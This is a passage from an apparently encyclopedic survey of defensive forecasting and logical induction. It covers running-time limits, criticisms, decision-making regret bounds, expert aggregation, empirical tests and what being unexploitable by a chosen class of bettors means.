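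Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, generalizes the method of logical induction and notes that similar ideas had appeared in a somewhat simpler setting under the name "defensive forecasting". According to Kosoy, the earlier work differs in that each forecast is a single probability for the next binary observation. This is true of the 2005 theorem, but Vovk and colleagues also treated forecasts with many dimensions. In an online discussion of logical induction, one commenter proposed that introductions to the subject should mention defensive forecasting as a precursor.

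The theorem for continuous strategies appeared more than ten years before MarketMaker. It is unclear from the omission whether Garrabrant and colleagues knew of the theorem. They contributed the definition of exploitation for questions that may never be settled, the budgeting of traders whose bets stay open, and the long list of properties that follow.

### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They do not state a running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions.

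Two parts of the construction clearly require a lot of computation. MarketMaker tries price lists one after another, and the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of sentences, as in other searches for a safe forecast in many dimensions. Budgeter must consider every plausible labelling of the sentences a trader has used so far. With 100 sentences, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, or about 10³⁰.

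Faster computers would not remove the second problem. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every ε, a day f(φ, ε) after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. The following procedure would then decide whether any given φ is provable:

1. Search for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer yes.
2. At the same time, search for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If they turn up, answer no.

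If φ is provable, the second search never succeeds, by the definition of f. If φ is not provable, its price converges to a number below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide provability in a theory that can describe computations, so no logical inductor has a computable f of this kind.

The algorithm is therefore a proof that the criterion can be met. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the algorithm to Solomonoff's predictor, which no program can compute but which inspired practical methods for combining experts. They also point out that the algorithm cannot concentrate on a question someone wants answered, because it works through all sentences and all traders in a fixed order.

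### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism, made in online discussions of the paper, is that the criterion requires each trader's gains to stop eventually, but by no particular day. On any given day, only finitely many traders have joined, so infinitely many of the promised patterns have not yet influenced the prices. Critics illustrate this with an altered program that admits no new traders after day N, for some enormous N. The altered program fails the criterion, but its prices are the same as the original's until day N, so the criterion does not constrain the prices anyone would actually see.

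Defenders reply that a common deadline for all traders is impossible. Suppose a hard calculation has 1,000 possible answers and the market has no reason to favour any of them. Some short-lived trader has the right answer written into its program and can multiply its money a thousandfold. This can happen on any day, so the market never reaches a point after which all traders are harmless. One can instead ask for a limit on each trader's total gain that depends on its initial weight. Learning theory has similar results, which limit how many mistakes a learner makes but not when it makes them. Bayesian inference also takes longer to find a hypothesis that started with a low probability.

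The reply works for the program, which has such a limit, but not for the criterion, which a market can satisfy without any useful limit. The usefulness of the limit of 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ also depends on the order of the list. If a valuable trader is number 1,000, it may gain up to 3 · 2¹⁰⁰¹ before the guarantee has any effect. Defenders suggest ordering traders by the length of their programs, arguing that simple patterns are more often useful. Critics answer that any success would then be due to the good order, and that the criterion allows every order. The critics are right about this, and the same holds for mixtures in defensive forecasting.

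A second puzzle is that some trader could exploit a market that used a logical inductor's limiting prices from the start and never changed them. It seems odd that the inductor's perfected beliefs should fail a test that the beliefs leading up to them pass. Defenders answer that the constant prices would satisfy a weaker criterion, and that the two criteria appear to coincide for methods that must work with every deductive process, although the proof is unpublished.

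Some researchers who use the theory doubt that any practical algorithm will look much like it, because fixed points are so hard to find.

### Incomplete models

Kosoy moved the method from logic to ordinary sequences of observations. An *incomplete model* describes only some features of a sequence. For example, one such model might require every second bit to repeat the bit before it, without constraining the other bits. Formally, an incomplete model is the convex set of all probability measures with the stated features.

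The forecaster in Kosoy's theorem receives a countable list of incomplete models. If the true source of the observations satisfies one of them, the forecasts converge to that model with probability one. The source may satisfy several models at once, and the forecasts then converge to each of them. The parts that a model leaves open may be arbitrarily complicated and may even depend on the forecasts.

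The proof assigns each model a set of gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true. The forecaster sets prices at which all the gamblers together make no profit, so each can gain only a limited amount. If the forecasts stayed away from a true model, its gamblers' gains would grow without limit, contradicting this bound. Each forecast covers the infinite future, so the proof needs a fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces. Kosoy does not consider how much computation the forecasts would take.

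A model can also restrict probabilities, for example by requiring each of three possible observations to have a probability of at least 0.1. This restriction holds for any process seen through a faulty sensor that reports a uniformly random value 30% of the time.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtains a finite bound for such models, but for a predictor that is not a program. The predictor uses a *reflective oracle*, which answers whether a randomized program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given threshold, even if that program consults the same oracle. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids the contradictions that Dawid's construction would otherwise produce.

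In the example of the repeated bits, Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that repeats the previous bit at every second position and copies the predictor's own probabilities everywhere else. At the copied positions, the two have the same log loss. At the repeated positions, the hypothesis has no loss, and the predictor's total log loss is at most (K + C) ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis from the predictor's forecasts, and C is a constant. The predictor loses at least ln 2 each time it gives a repeated bit a probability of at most one half, so it can do this at most K + C times, however long the sequence is. Critics of logical induction found this kind of bound missing, though it still doesn't show when the mistakes occur.

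### Other logics, decisions and smaller classes

Logical inductors approach classical logic because the definition of plausible worlds assumes it. A later proposal drops this assumption and starts from exchanges that are safe whatever the prices turn out to be. For example, a ticket that pays if it rains is always worth at least as much as one that pays only if it is both cloudy and rainy, so swapping the second for the first is safe. This kind of exchange corresponds to implication. Money corresponds to a sentence that is certainly true, since no ticket can be worth more than 1. Someone who sells a ticket short has to set aside 1 as security, and the short position and the security together are worth 1 minus the ticket's price. This matches the rule for "not" in Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth. The proposal is a sketch and does not yet include a computable market.

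In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach to decisions. Their agent repeatedly chooses among options and estimates how much each choice will earn. In the long run, it must not overestimate its earnings on average. If a rival strategy's estimates keep exceeding what the agent expects to earn, the agent must try that strategy's recommendations until the results have discredited it.

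*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) shows that the order of the choices matters by constructing, for any computable trader chosen first, a computable path of asset prices that moves against every position the trader takes. Each path works against a single trader, as MarketMaker's prices do, whereas TradingFirm extends the protection to a whole class of traders.

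The class need not contain all polynomial-time traders. Garrabrant and colleagues say their method would also work with linear-time traders, though it would lose some of its guarantees. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then using gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to find roughly stable prices. In 2016 they called it an open empirical question whether such a program would learn logical patterns.

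Recent work on defensive forecasting already uses small classes for ordinary outcomes. Perdomo and Recht use a list of features that all influence the forecasts from the first round, whereas most traders in logical induction join much later. Such a list would still be harder to use for mathematical sentences, because many of them need prices at the same time and the errors become known only when proofs arrive.

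## From forecasts to decisions, and results on data

The guarantees so far concern the forecasts themselves, such as their calibration or Skeptic's capital. People who use forecasts want to make good decisions. Vovk separates these aims by distinguishing three kinds of prediction:

- A *statement* makes a claim about the world. Observers can test it and reject it as false, as Skeptic does by betting.
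- A *frequentist prediction* succeeds if it matches how often events happen, as a calibrated forecast does.
- A *decision* is never true or false, only good or bad. A loss function, which gives the cost of each decision under each outcome, measures its quality.

A decision in this sense need not look like a prediction. In Cover's investment game, for example, the player divides money among several stocks each day, and the loss falls as the money grows. Vovk considers statements more fundamental than frequentist predictions. Forecasts that withstand suitable bets match the frequencies, which leads to good decisions.

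### Acting as if the forecasts were true

Suppose a fruit grower decides every evening whether to protect an orchard from frost. Protection costs 0.3, and frost costs 1 if the orchard is unprotected. In *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function*, Vovk calls the difference between a decision's two possible losses its *exposure*.

| Decision | Loss if frost | Loss if no frost | Exposure |
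|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the forecast probability of frost is p, the expected loss is 0.3 for protecting the orchard and p for doing nothing, so the grower should protect it when p is above 0.3. This is good advice if p is the true probability, but a defensive forecaster doesn't claim to know the true probability, and the outcomes may not have one. Perdomo and Recht show that the grower can still follow the advice as long as the forecasts pass two tests designed for this decision.

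The grower's regret is the total loss beyond that of the best fixed decision in hindsight. Write ℓ(a, y) for the loss of decision a under outcome y, g(a) for its exposure, and ℓ(a, p) for its expected loss at forecast p. Then

ℓ(a, y) − ℓ(a, p) = g(a)(y − p).

The right side is the gain of a Skeptic who stakes g(a). Actual losses can therefore exceed expected losses by no more than this Skeptic gains.

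Let π(p) be the decision with the smallest expected loss at forecast p. The argument has three steps:

1. The grower's total loss is close to its expected value under the forecasts. The two differ by the sum of g(π(pₜ))(yₜ − pₜ) over all rounds.
2. In every round, π(pₜ) has an expected loss no greater than that of any fixed decision a.
3. The expected total loss of a is close to its actual total loss. These differ by g(a) times the sum of yₜ − pₜ.

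Forecaster can keep both differences small with the bookkeeping method described earlier. Let B be the largest possible exposure, ignoring its sign. The feature list consists of g(π(p)) and the constant B, so its length is at most B√2. After T rounds, each difference is at most B√(2T), and the regret is therefore at most

2B√(2T).

With B = 1 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 283, or 0.028 per round. The same proof gives a slightly better bound on the regret, 2B√T, or 200, because the two differences come from the two components of a single error vector and so cannot both be at their maximum.

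The guarantee's usefulness depends on the size of the total loss. If frost comes on 10% of nights, a grower who never protects the orchard loses 1,000 over 10,000 nights, and Perdomo and Recht's bound allows a loss 28% higher. Over 1,000 nights, it allows a loss 89% higher. The guarantee is therefore weak for someone who makes a few hundred decisions but valuable for a system that makes millions.

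### Which tests a decision needs

The grower may want to compete with rules that use data, such as protecting the orchard when the evening temperature is below 2 °C. The third step then tests the forecasts against each rule's exposure, which depends on the data but not on the forecast. Vovk points out that the argument needs calibration only for the function g(π(p)), together with resolution for the competing rules. Forecaster can thus serve one user well without being calibrated in general.

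The error bounds are modest for linear rules. Suppose the loss is the squared error, and both the data vector and the rule's list of weights have length at most 1. Perdomo and Recht's two bounds add up to about 7.7√T over T rounds, or 0.077 a round when T is 10,000. Ordinary online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each error, has a similar guarantee. Defensive forecasting has the advantage that Forecaster can pursue several goals at once by joining their feature lists.

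This also lets one forecast serve several users. Suppose k users have different loss functions, each with exposure at most B. Forecaster needs one feature for each user plus a constant, and the same proof shows that each user's regret is at most 2B√((k + 1)T). For 24 users and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 1,000B, or 0.1B per round.

Vovk turned the argument into a general recipe:

1. Choose a goal that someone who knew the true probabilities could reach. The goal must refer only to observable things, such as decisions and outcomes.
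2. Find a decision strategy that reaches the goal with the true probabilities.
3. Identify the law of probability on which the proof relies, and express it as a continuous strategy for Skeptic.
4. Make forecasts that defeat this strategy, and use them in place of the true probabilities.

### When the best decision jumps

The grower's best decision switches at p = 0.3, where the exposure jumps from 1 to 0. Forecaster's method requires features that change continuously with the forecast, so the bound doesn't yet apply to the orchard. Perdomo and Recht state this condition. Squared error satisfies it because the best decision is to announce p itself, which gives an exposure of 1 − 2p. A loss of 1 for every wrong yes-or-no answer violates it because the best answer switches at p = 0.5.

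With this yes-or-no loss, no deterministic method can have low regret. Reality can make every answer wrong, so the method loses T over T rounds, while the better of the two constant answers loses at most T/2.

Vovk compares a decision-maker at the threshold to Buridan's ass, the proverbial animal that cannot choose between two equally attractive options. One remedy is to switch gradually. If the grower can protect part of the orchard, the protected share can rise steadily from 0 at p = 0.29 to 1 at p = 0.31. Near the threshold the two decisions have almost the same expected loss, so partial protection adds at most 0.00125 to the expected loss each night. Over 10,000 nights, this raises the regret bound from 283 to about 295. A steeper rise would add even less, although Forecaster might then need to announce p to more decimal places.

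If the decision cannot be split, the grower can choose at random, using the share as a probability, as long as Reality cannot see the draw before choosing the outcome. Vovk's bound for randomized decisions includes an allowance for bad luck in the draws. For losses between 0 and 1, this allowance is about 303 over 10,000 rounds if the bound is to hold with 99% probability.

In his paper on convex losses, Vovk avoids a compromise by having Forecaster announce a second number, q, which users apply only when p leaves them indifferent. If the grower is indifferent at p = 0.3 and q is 0.4, the grower protects 40% of the orchard. At any other p, the grower ignores q. When p reaches 0.3, q moves from 0 to 1 before p changes further, so the exposure falls gradually even though the grower always makes an optimal decision. Skeptic's payoff still depends only on p and the outcome, and the original proof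 works with pairs (p, q) in place of single forecasts.

### The choice of competitors

Low regret means little if all the competitors do badly. Take a sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, which Vovk and colleagues used to try out K29. Laplace's rule is a classical method that announces (k + 1)/(n + 1) in round n if k ones have occurred so far. If half the tosses give a 1, the total squared errors are approximately:

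| Rule | Coin tosses | Zeros | Ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| Laplace's rule | 250 | 125 | 375 | 750 |
| Repeat the last bit | 500 | 1 | 1 | 502 |
| 0.5 for 1,000 rounds, then repeat the last bit | 250 | 1 | 1 | 252 |

Half the outcomes are ones, so 0.5 is the best constant forecast. Laplace's rule has almost no regret relative to constants, yet its loss is about three times that of the last rule in the table. A forecaster who wants to exploit long runs has to include among the competitors some rules that detect them.

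A poor choice of performance measure can have even worse results. Perdomo and Recht analyse a rule for predicting quantiles, which a shop could use to order enough milk to meet demand on 90% of days. The shop orders the largest possible amount whenever it has met demand on at most 90% of days so far, and otherwise orders nothing. If there is some demand every day, the share of days on which the shop meets it differs from 90% by at most 0.9/(T − 1) after T days. The shop reaches its target without using any information about how much milk people want. This can be ruled out by requiring the 90% share separately for different kinds of days, such as weekdays and weekends.

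A larger class of competitors makes the guarantee more meaningful but slower to take effect. Vovk considers competitors that base their forecast on one number between −c and c, where the forecast changes by at most d per unit change in that number. For squared error, his algorithm does almost as well as the best of them once the number of rounds is much larger than cd², which is 250 when c = 10 and d = 5.

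Matching the performance of rougher decision rules takes even more rounds. A 2005 paper by Vovk, summarized in Royal Holloway's list of working papers, measures roughness by an exponent h, where a small change u in the data may change the decision by about uʰ. The guaranteed average excess loss over N rounds shrinks like 1/√N when h is just above 1/2, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. When h is just above 1/4, it shrinks like N^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many.

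All these comparisons use the outcomes that occurred. Vovk therefore limits the interpretation to "small" decision-makers, whose decisions do not affect later outcomes. The grower is small in this sense, because protecting trees doesn't change the weather. For a large decision-maker such as a central bank, the regret bound would still be correct, but it would not show how well another policy would have worked, because a different interest rate would have led to different inflation. Vovk adds that large decision-makers can still use the algorithms for prediction.

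The bounds also cover only past rounds, so a statement about new cases needs an assumption that links them to the old ones. Perdomo and Recht assume that all cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The forecaster processes n past cases in order, producing n prediction rules, and applies one of these rules, picked at random, to the new case. If the regret over the n cases is at most R, the expected loss on the new case exceeds that of the best competitor by at most R/n. If nights were independent draws of this kind, the grower's 0.028 a night would also hold, on average, for a future night.

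Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, extends the betting approach to forecasts several steps ahead and uses these forecasts to make almost optimal decisions. This matters when a decision's consequences take several rounds to appear.

### Experts and the Aggregating Algorithm

The competitors may also be experts who announce their own forecasts in every round. Vovk's *Aggregating Algorithm*, an older method from learning theory, already handled this situation. In 2005, Vovk and colleagues described it and defensive forecasting as "in a sense dual". The Aggregating Algorithm starts from a loss function and mixes forecasting strategies, while defensive forecasting starts from a law of probability and mixes strategies for Skeptic.

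Alexey Chernov, Yuri Kalnishkan, Fedor Zhdanov and Vovk later found that both approaches lead to the same procedure in the standard expert setting. Squared error shows why. Suppose expert j announces fⱼ and has a weight wⱼ proportional to exp(−2Lⱼ), where Lⱼ is the expert's total loss so far. The Aggregating Algorithm chooses a forecast p such that, for both outcomes y,

(p − y)² ≤ −½ ln Σ wⱼ exp(−2(fⱼ − y)²).

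Perdomo and Recht's defensive method turns each expert into a bettor. The bettor's capital is exp(2D), where D is the learner's total loss minus the expert's. At the learner's odds, this capital cannot grow on average. The learner chooses p so that the bettors' combined capital does not grow under either outcome:

Σ wⱼ exp(2(p − y)² − 2(fⱼ − y)²) ≤ 1.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the first inequality again.

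The regret bound then follows from the rule for mixtures. With N experts of equal initial weight, no bettor's capital can exceed N, so the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most (ln N)/2. For 100 experts this is about 2.3, regardless of the number of rounds T. Such a small bound depends on the curvature of squared error. For general loss functions, Perdomo and Recht cite a method whose regret grows like √(T ln N).

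Suppose one expert always forecasts 0.8, another always forecasts 0.2, and the first outcome is 1. The first expert's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.77, and the learner's next forecast is about 0.65. With log loss instead of squared error, the weights are the capital shares of the Kelly bettors described earlier, and the next forecast is the average of their beliefs weighted by capital, which is 0.68.

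The calculation changes if the experts react to the learner's forecast. Vovk calls them "second-guessing" experts, and each supplies a function fⱼ(p) instead of a number. The learner can no longer combine the advice first and then announce the result, because the result would change the advice. Suppose the learner uses log loss and gives equal weight to an expert who always says 0.8 and a contrarian who says 1 − p. The learner's forecast must then satisfy

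p = ½ · 0.8 + ½(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.6. The contrarian says 0.4, and the average of 0.8 and 0.4 is indeed 0.6.

Defensive forecasting can solve such equations with its usual search for a zero if each expert's advice changes continuously with p. Perdomo and Recht note that the regret bounds stay the same. If the only expert were a contrarian who says 0.9 whenever p is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise, the learner would have no solution.

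Experts may also disagree about how to measure losses. According to the Royal Holloway list, Chernov and Vovk studied a learner who tries to do nearly as well as each expert under the loss function that expert chooses.

### Experiments

Vovk and colleagues compared K29 (σ = 0.01) with Laplace's rule on the sequence of coin tosses, zeros and ones from the table above. During the 1,000 coin tosses, the two methods gave almost identical forecasts.

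K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, whereas Laplace's rule, by its formula, falls only to about 0.25 after 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, K29's forecasts rose again but lingered around 0.5. The kernel ignores how long ago a round took place, so the errors from the coin tosses count again when the forecast returns to 0.5. Laplace's rule takes all 1,000 ones to get back to about 0.5.

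The experiment shows that K29 can react to an unannounced change, but not that it predicts well in general. The test used a single artificial sequence with no accompanying data, and a single competitor known to adapt slowly. Vovk and colleagues published graphs of the forecasts but did not report the losses. A simple average of the most recent outcomes would have been a fairer competitor, because it also adapts quickly.

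Vovk also tested K29 on real data in his October 2004 working paper, *Experiments with the K29 algorithm*. The Royal Holloway list calls the data "a popular benchmark data set". Vovk and colleagues mention these experiments in one sentence, where they write that K29 "performs well" but give no error rates and name no competing methods.

Finance is the other area where researchers have tried the method. The blog post *Que-sais je?* (2017) lists a 2010 work by Shafer and S. Ring, *Predicting bond yields using defensive forecasting*, but it appears in neither the Royal Holloway list nor Perdomo and Recht's survey. V'yugin combined defensive forecasting with randomized calibration in a stock-trading algorithm, which beat the market on historical prices when he ignored transaction costs.

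That omission may be decisive. In 2007, Wei Wu and Shafer used betting strategies to test whether some groups of US stocks predictably follow others. According to the Royal Holloway list, they found statistically significant patterns, but market frictions were enough to explain them. A trading algorithm that profits only when trading is free may be exploiting the same sort of pattern.

Researchers have more often used real data to test existing forecasts and prices by betting against them. In 2009, Kei Takeuchi, Takemura and Masayuki Kumon bet against the hypothesis that stock prices on the Tokyo Stock Exchange are fair odds, and rejected it for many stocks. In 2012, Kumon, Jing Li, Takemura and Takeuchi bet against the Japan Meteorological Agency's rain forecasts, using a strategy based on logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. According to the list, the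 strategy performed well.

The rain forecasts would make a good trial for defensive forecasting. If the bettors' strategy is continuous, a defensive forecaster could use it as the test and choose forecasts that keep it from gaining capital over the same days. The trial would be interesting mainly because the theorem doesn't guarantee that these forecasts would also have a lower squared error than the agency's.

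Recent work has added more to the theory than to the results on data. The Royal Holloway list runs to September 2026, but its newest paper under defensive forecasting dates from 2009. Perdomo and Recht describe the method as practical in their 2025 survey and give short algorithms for many problems, but they report no experiments. The case for using defensive forecasting on real data therefore rests mainly on its proven bounds, which are often too loose at realistic sample sizes to show whether it would beat a standard method.

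## What it means to be unexploitable by a chosen class

Each guarantee so far protects only against particular bettors, such as a weighted list of strategies or all polynomial-time traders. Whether this protection is worth having depends on which bettors it leaves out and on what a real agent has to assume.

After n rounds, a strategy with stakes s₁, …, sₙ has gained

Gₙ = s₁(y₁ − p₁) + … + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

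A strategy *exploits* an agent's odds if it can never lose more than some fixed sum b but its gain Gₙ eventually exceeds every limit. An agent is *unexploitable relative to a class* of strategies if no strategy in the class exploits its odds, whatever the outcomes.

The limit on losses excludes the gambler who doubles the bet after every loss. If the agent is a program, the definition must also restrict gamblers to a class, because every program that computes its odds from past outcomes alone can be exploited by some computable strategy. Logical induction uses a definition of this kind, with polynomial-time traders as the class.

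The definition rules out only unlimited gains, so in practice one also wants a bound on each strategy's capital, such as 1/w for a strategy with weight w.

### Coherent odds can lose, and incoherent odds can be safe

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti required that an agent's odds allow no Dutch book at all, rather than none from a chosen class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the rules for such odds. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, every tautology has probability 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Odds allow a Dutch book exactly when they break at least one of these rules.

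A forecaster whose odds are coherent can still lose money steadily. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance every working day that the morning train will be late, and treats the days as independent. These odds come from a probability measure, so no Dutch book exists. But the train is late every Friday and on no other day. A bettor who notices this and stakes a tenth of their capital on a late train each Friday multiplies their capital by 1.4 a week, and has about 111 times the starting sum after 14 weeks. These bets are not a Dutch book because the bettor would have lost money if the train had been on time every Friday.

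Incoherent odds, however, can be safe. Suppose someone multiplies two large secret primes each day, publishes the product m, and reveals the primes the next day. The agent sets odds on two claims: A, that the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and B, that the larger prime does. Every published m leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 21 = 3 × 7 and 65 = 5 × 13 do, so A and B are either both true or both false.

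An agent that overlooks this link might price A and B at 0.5 each and "A and B" at 0.25. A bettor who knows the link sells a ticket on A for 0.5 and buys one on "A and B" for 0.25. The two tickets always pay the same amount, so the bettor makes 0.25 a day without risk. Finding this bet takes only a division by 4.

Raising the price of "A and B" to 0.5 removes the bet, but the odds remain incoherent. Arithmetic determines whether A is true, so odds consistent with every consequence of arithmetic must price A at 0 or 1. But suppose both kinds of product are equally common, and bettors in the class cannot tell them apart without factoring m, which is too large for them to factor. Then they can do no better against a price of 0.5 than against a fair coin. A bettor outside the class who can factor m wins every day.

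### Dutch books for reasoners who have not finished thinking

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, weakens the classical standard in another way, developing a proposal that Ian Hacking made in 1967. A Dutch book makes the agent lose money in every possible world, so the standard depends on which worlds count as possible. Pettigrew counts the *personally possible* worlds, which the agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. For someone who has never thought about remainders, these include worlds where A is true and B is false, so a price of 0.25 for "A and B" is then rational.

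Each world that counts as possible can be written as a list, with 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one. By de Finetti's theorem, an agent's prices avoid a Dutch book exactly when they are a weighted average of these lists. Suppose an agent prices three sentences A, B and C without realizing that C means "A or B". All eight combinations of true and false then count as possible, and any three prices from 0 to 1 are allowed, even a lower price for C than for A. Once the agent learns what C means, only four combinations remain, and the price of C must be at least as high as the higher of the other two prices and no higher than their sum.

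This standard seems to excuse laziness, since an agent that never reasons never rules anything out. Pettigrew replies with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that, by the agent's own estimate, free information never makes a later decision worse on average. So an agent is at fault for not thinking if it expects the improvement in its decisions to be worth more than the effort. On this view, failing to factor a huge number is much easier to excuse than failing to divide by 4.

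Unlike Pettigrew's standard, which depends on what the agent has worked out, unexploitability depends on what the bettors can work out. An agent that had no reason to think about remainders is blameless on Pettigrew's account, but it still loses 0.25 a day if the class contains a bettor who knows the link.

One can also limit how many claims a bettor may combine. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers bettors who look for a sure profit by trading at most k logically linked claims. Suppose three candidates compete for one post, and an agent gives each a probability of 0.5. A bettor limited to two candidates finds no sure profit, because any two prices add up to 1. A bettor who can trade all three sells a ticket on each, collects 1.5 and pays out at most 1.

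For a fixed k, a program can check for such profits in polynomial time. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Removing the sure profits also improves accuracy. Dragonevskiy moves the prices to the nearest ones that allow no such profit, here 1/3 for each candidate. The sum of the squared errors then falls from 0.75 to 0.67 if one of the three gets the post, and to 0.33 if none does.

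Dragonevskiy tested small language models in this way, using the probability a model gives to answering "yes" as its price. Some bets combined different phrasings of one question, and others a claim with its negation. These bets made a sure profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training a model against a bettor who placed such bets reduced the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but half the training runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term to the training objective solved this problem.

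*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes a related dispute in philosophy. Jennifer Carr defends theories about ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power, and David Thorstad defends theories about limited ones. The paper places computable Bayesianism somewhere between the two.

### The argument for a limited agent

Avoiding sure losses is not enough, as the late trains show. Defensive forecasting also limits gains that depend on how the world turns out. The argument for it starts from the fact that an agent with limited computing power cannot avoid every Dutch book. Such an agent should at least protect itself against the bettors it is likely to meet, and it can do so under five conditions:

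1. It can name the class of bettors in advance.
2. It can work out their stakes before it commits to odds.
3. The stakes are continuous, or the agent can keep its random draws secret.
4. The bets settle soon.
5. Its own acts do not change later outcomes.

The last condition matters only if the agent also uses its odds to make decisions.

### A thousand bettors on the list and one off it

Suppose the agent guards against 1,000 strategies of equal weight. None of them can ever have more than 1,000 times its starting capital. A strategy could therefore increase its capital by 5% a round for at most 141 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, its capital could grow by an average of only about 0.07% a round.

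Let the strategies be Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs of 1/1,001, 2/1,001 and so on up to 1,000/1,001. If the event happens in every round, the most optimistic bettor wins the most. Its capital is about 630 after 1,000 rounds and 993 after 5,000, and never exceeds 1,000. If all the bettors play, the agent loses nothing overall because the other bettors' losses cover these winnings, but if only the optimist bets real money, the agent has to pay.

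Suppose instead that the event happens in every odd round and in no even round. The agent announces 0.5 before each odd round and a higher number before each even round. A bettor outside the list who bets everything on this pattern at least doubles their capital each round. This bettor has about 2,770 after 10 rounds and 3.9 million after 20.

The 1/w bound covers only accounts in the mixture, so nothing limits the gains of a newcomer whose account is not included. That account can grow while the mixture's total stays the same. A bettor outside the class can still follow a very simple rule.

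One defence is that no list could satisfy every critic. After any 10 rounds, one of the 1,024 possible sequences of yes-or-no bets will have been right every time, so a critic who looks back can always find a strategy that would have won. Vovk therefore asks forecasters to agree in advance on how others will test them, and Perdomo and Recht also start from an evaluation specified beforehand. Fixing the test in advance answers critics who choose their strategy afterwards, but not a bettor who announced the alternation before the first round.

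### Adding strategies over time

The agent can still learn from such a loss by adding the winning strategy to its mixture. It gives the new strategy a share v of the mixture's current capital and multiplies every older weight by 1 − v. The mixture's total capital still cannot rise, so from then on the new strategy can multiply its capital by at most 1/v, but the agent cannot recover what it has already lost.

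If the agent adds the alternating bettor after round 10 with v = 1/4, its next four forecasts are about 0.63, 0.32, 0.80 and 0.14, and the outcomes are 1, 0, 1 and 0. From this point the alternating bettor can at most quadruple its capital, as long as the agent adds no more strategies. The limit for each of the original 1,000 strategies rises from 1,000 to 1,333.

Adding many strategies can weaken the original protection. If each added strategy gets 1% of the capital, the original limit rises to about 2,700 after 100 additions and 23 million after 1,000. If the jth added strategy instead gets a share of 1/(j + 1)², the original limit never exceeds 2,000, however many are added. This is equivalent to reserving half the starting capital for future strategies. Later strategies then have little weight, so the jth can multiply its money by up to (j + 1)(j + 2), which is about 10,300 for the hundredth.

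These additions protect the agent against patterns it has already seen, but an opponent who keeps inventing new patterns can profit from each one until the agent notices it.

### Knowing the stakes beforehand

Real bettors don't disclose their rules, but the agent can do without them as long as its list contains a rule that makes the same bets. It must run every rule on the list before announcing a forecast. With 1,000 rules and 46 trial forecasts, it computes 46,000 stakes per round, which takes 46 seconds if each stake takes a millisecond and more than five years if each takes an hour.

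Bettors with better information are a more serious problem. Someone who saw a horse limping that morning may bet by a very simple rule, but the agent cannot compute the stake without knowing about the limp, however fast its computer is. The agent can instead quote two prices, say buying tickets at 0.4 and selling them at 0.6. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* notes that arguments like those of Ramsey and de Finetti also apply to such agents, whose odds should then determine lower and upper probabilities. The gap between the prices protects the agent from bettors with a slight advantage, but not from someone who knows the horse cannot win, and a wide gap gives users of the forecast very little information.

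### Rules that jump

The third condition concerns stakes that jump at a certain forecast. Vovk shows that a threshold in the data can be just as harmful. In his example, the agent predicts a number between −1 and 1, and Reality makes the outcome −1 if the prediction is at least zero and 1 otherwise. Before each prediction, Reality also displays a number x, which starts at 0. After the nth prediction, x rises by 1/3ⁿ if the prediction was at least zero and falls by the same amount otherwise.

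Each step is larger than all later steps combined, so x approaches a limit c, and x is below c whenever the next outcome is −1 and above c whenever it is 1. The rule "−1 below c, otherwise 1" is therefore right every time, while the agent is wrong every time. But no one can know c until the game is over, and the construction requires x to have unlimited precision. If x has only six decimal places, the steps become too small to record after about a dozen rounds. Excluding such rules therefore makes little difference when the data are coarse.

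Vovk expects that an agent would rarely need secret random draws against a neutral Reality, because a draw matters only when very different decisions look about equally good. He presents this as an intuition that still needs a precise statement.

### Late settlement and changing forecasts

If a bet takes K rounds to settle, the agent may repeat a mistake K times before seeing the first result. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk calculates what this can cost someone who always takes the decision with the smallest expected loss under the forecasts. Losses lie between 0 and 1. After N rounds, one of two things must be true. Either this person's total loss exceeds that of any other decision strategy by less than

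2√(KN ln(1/ε)),

or a Skeptic has multiplied the starting capital by at least 1/ε and so discredited the forecasts. For N = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound gives:

| Rounds until settlement (K) | Largest excess loss per decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 |
| 7 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.24 |
| 365 | 0.82 |

Vovk proves that a better analysis could not avoid growth in proportion to √(KN). In the extreme case, every decision is a guess about the same final outcome. If that outcome has a 40% chance of being 1, guessing 0 in every round is best, but there is a 40% chance that every guess is wrong.

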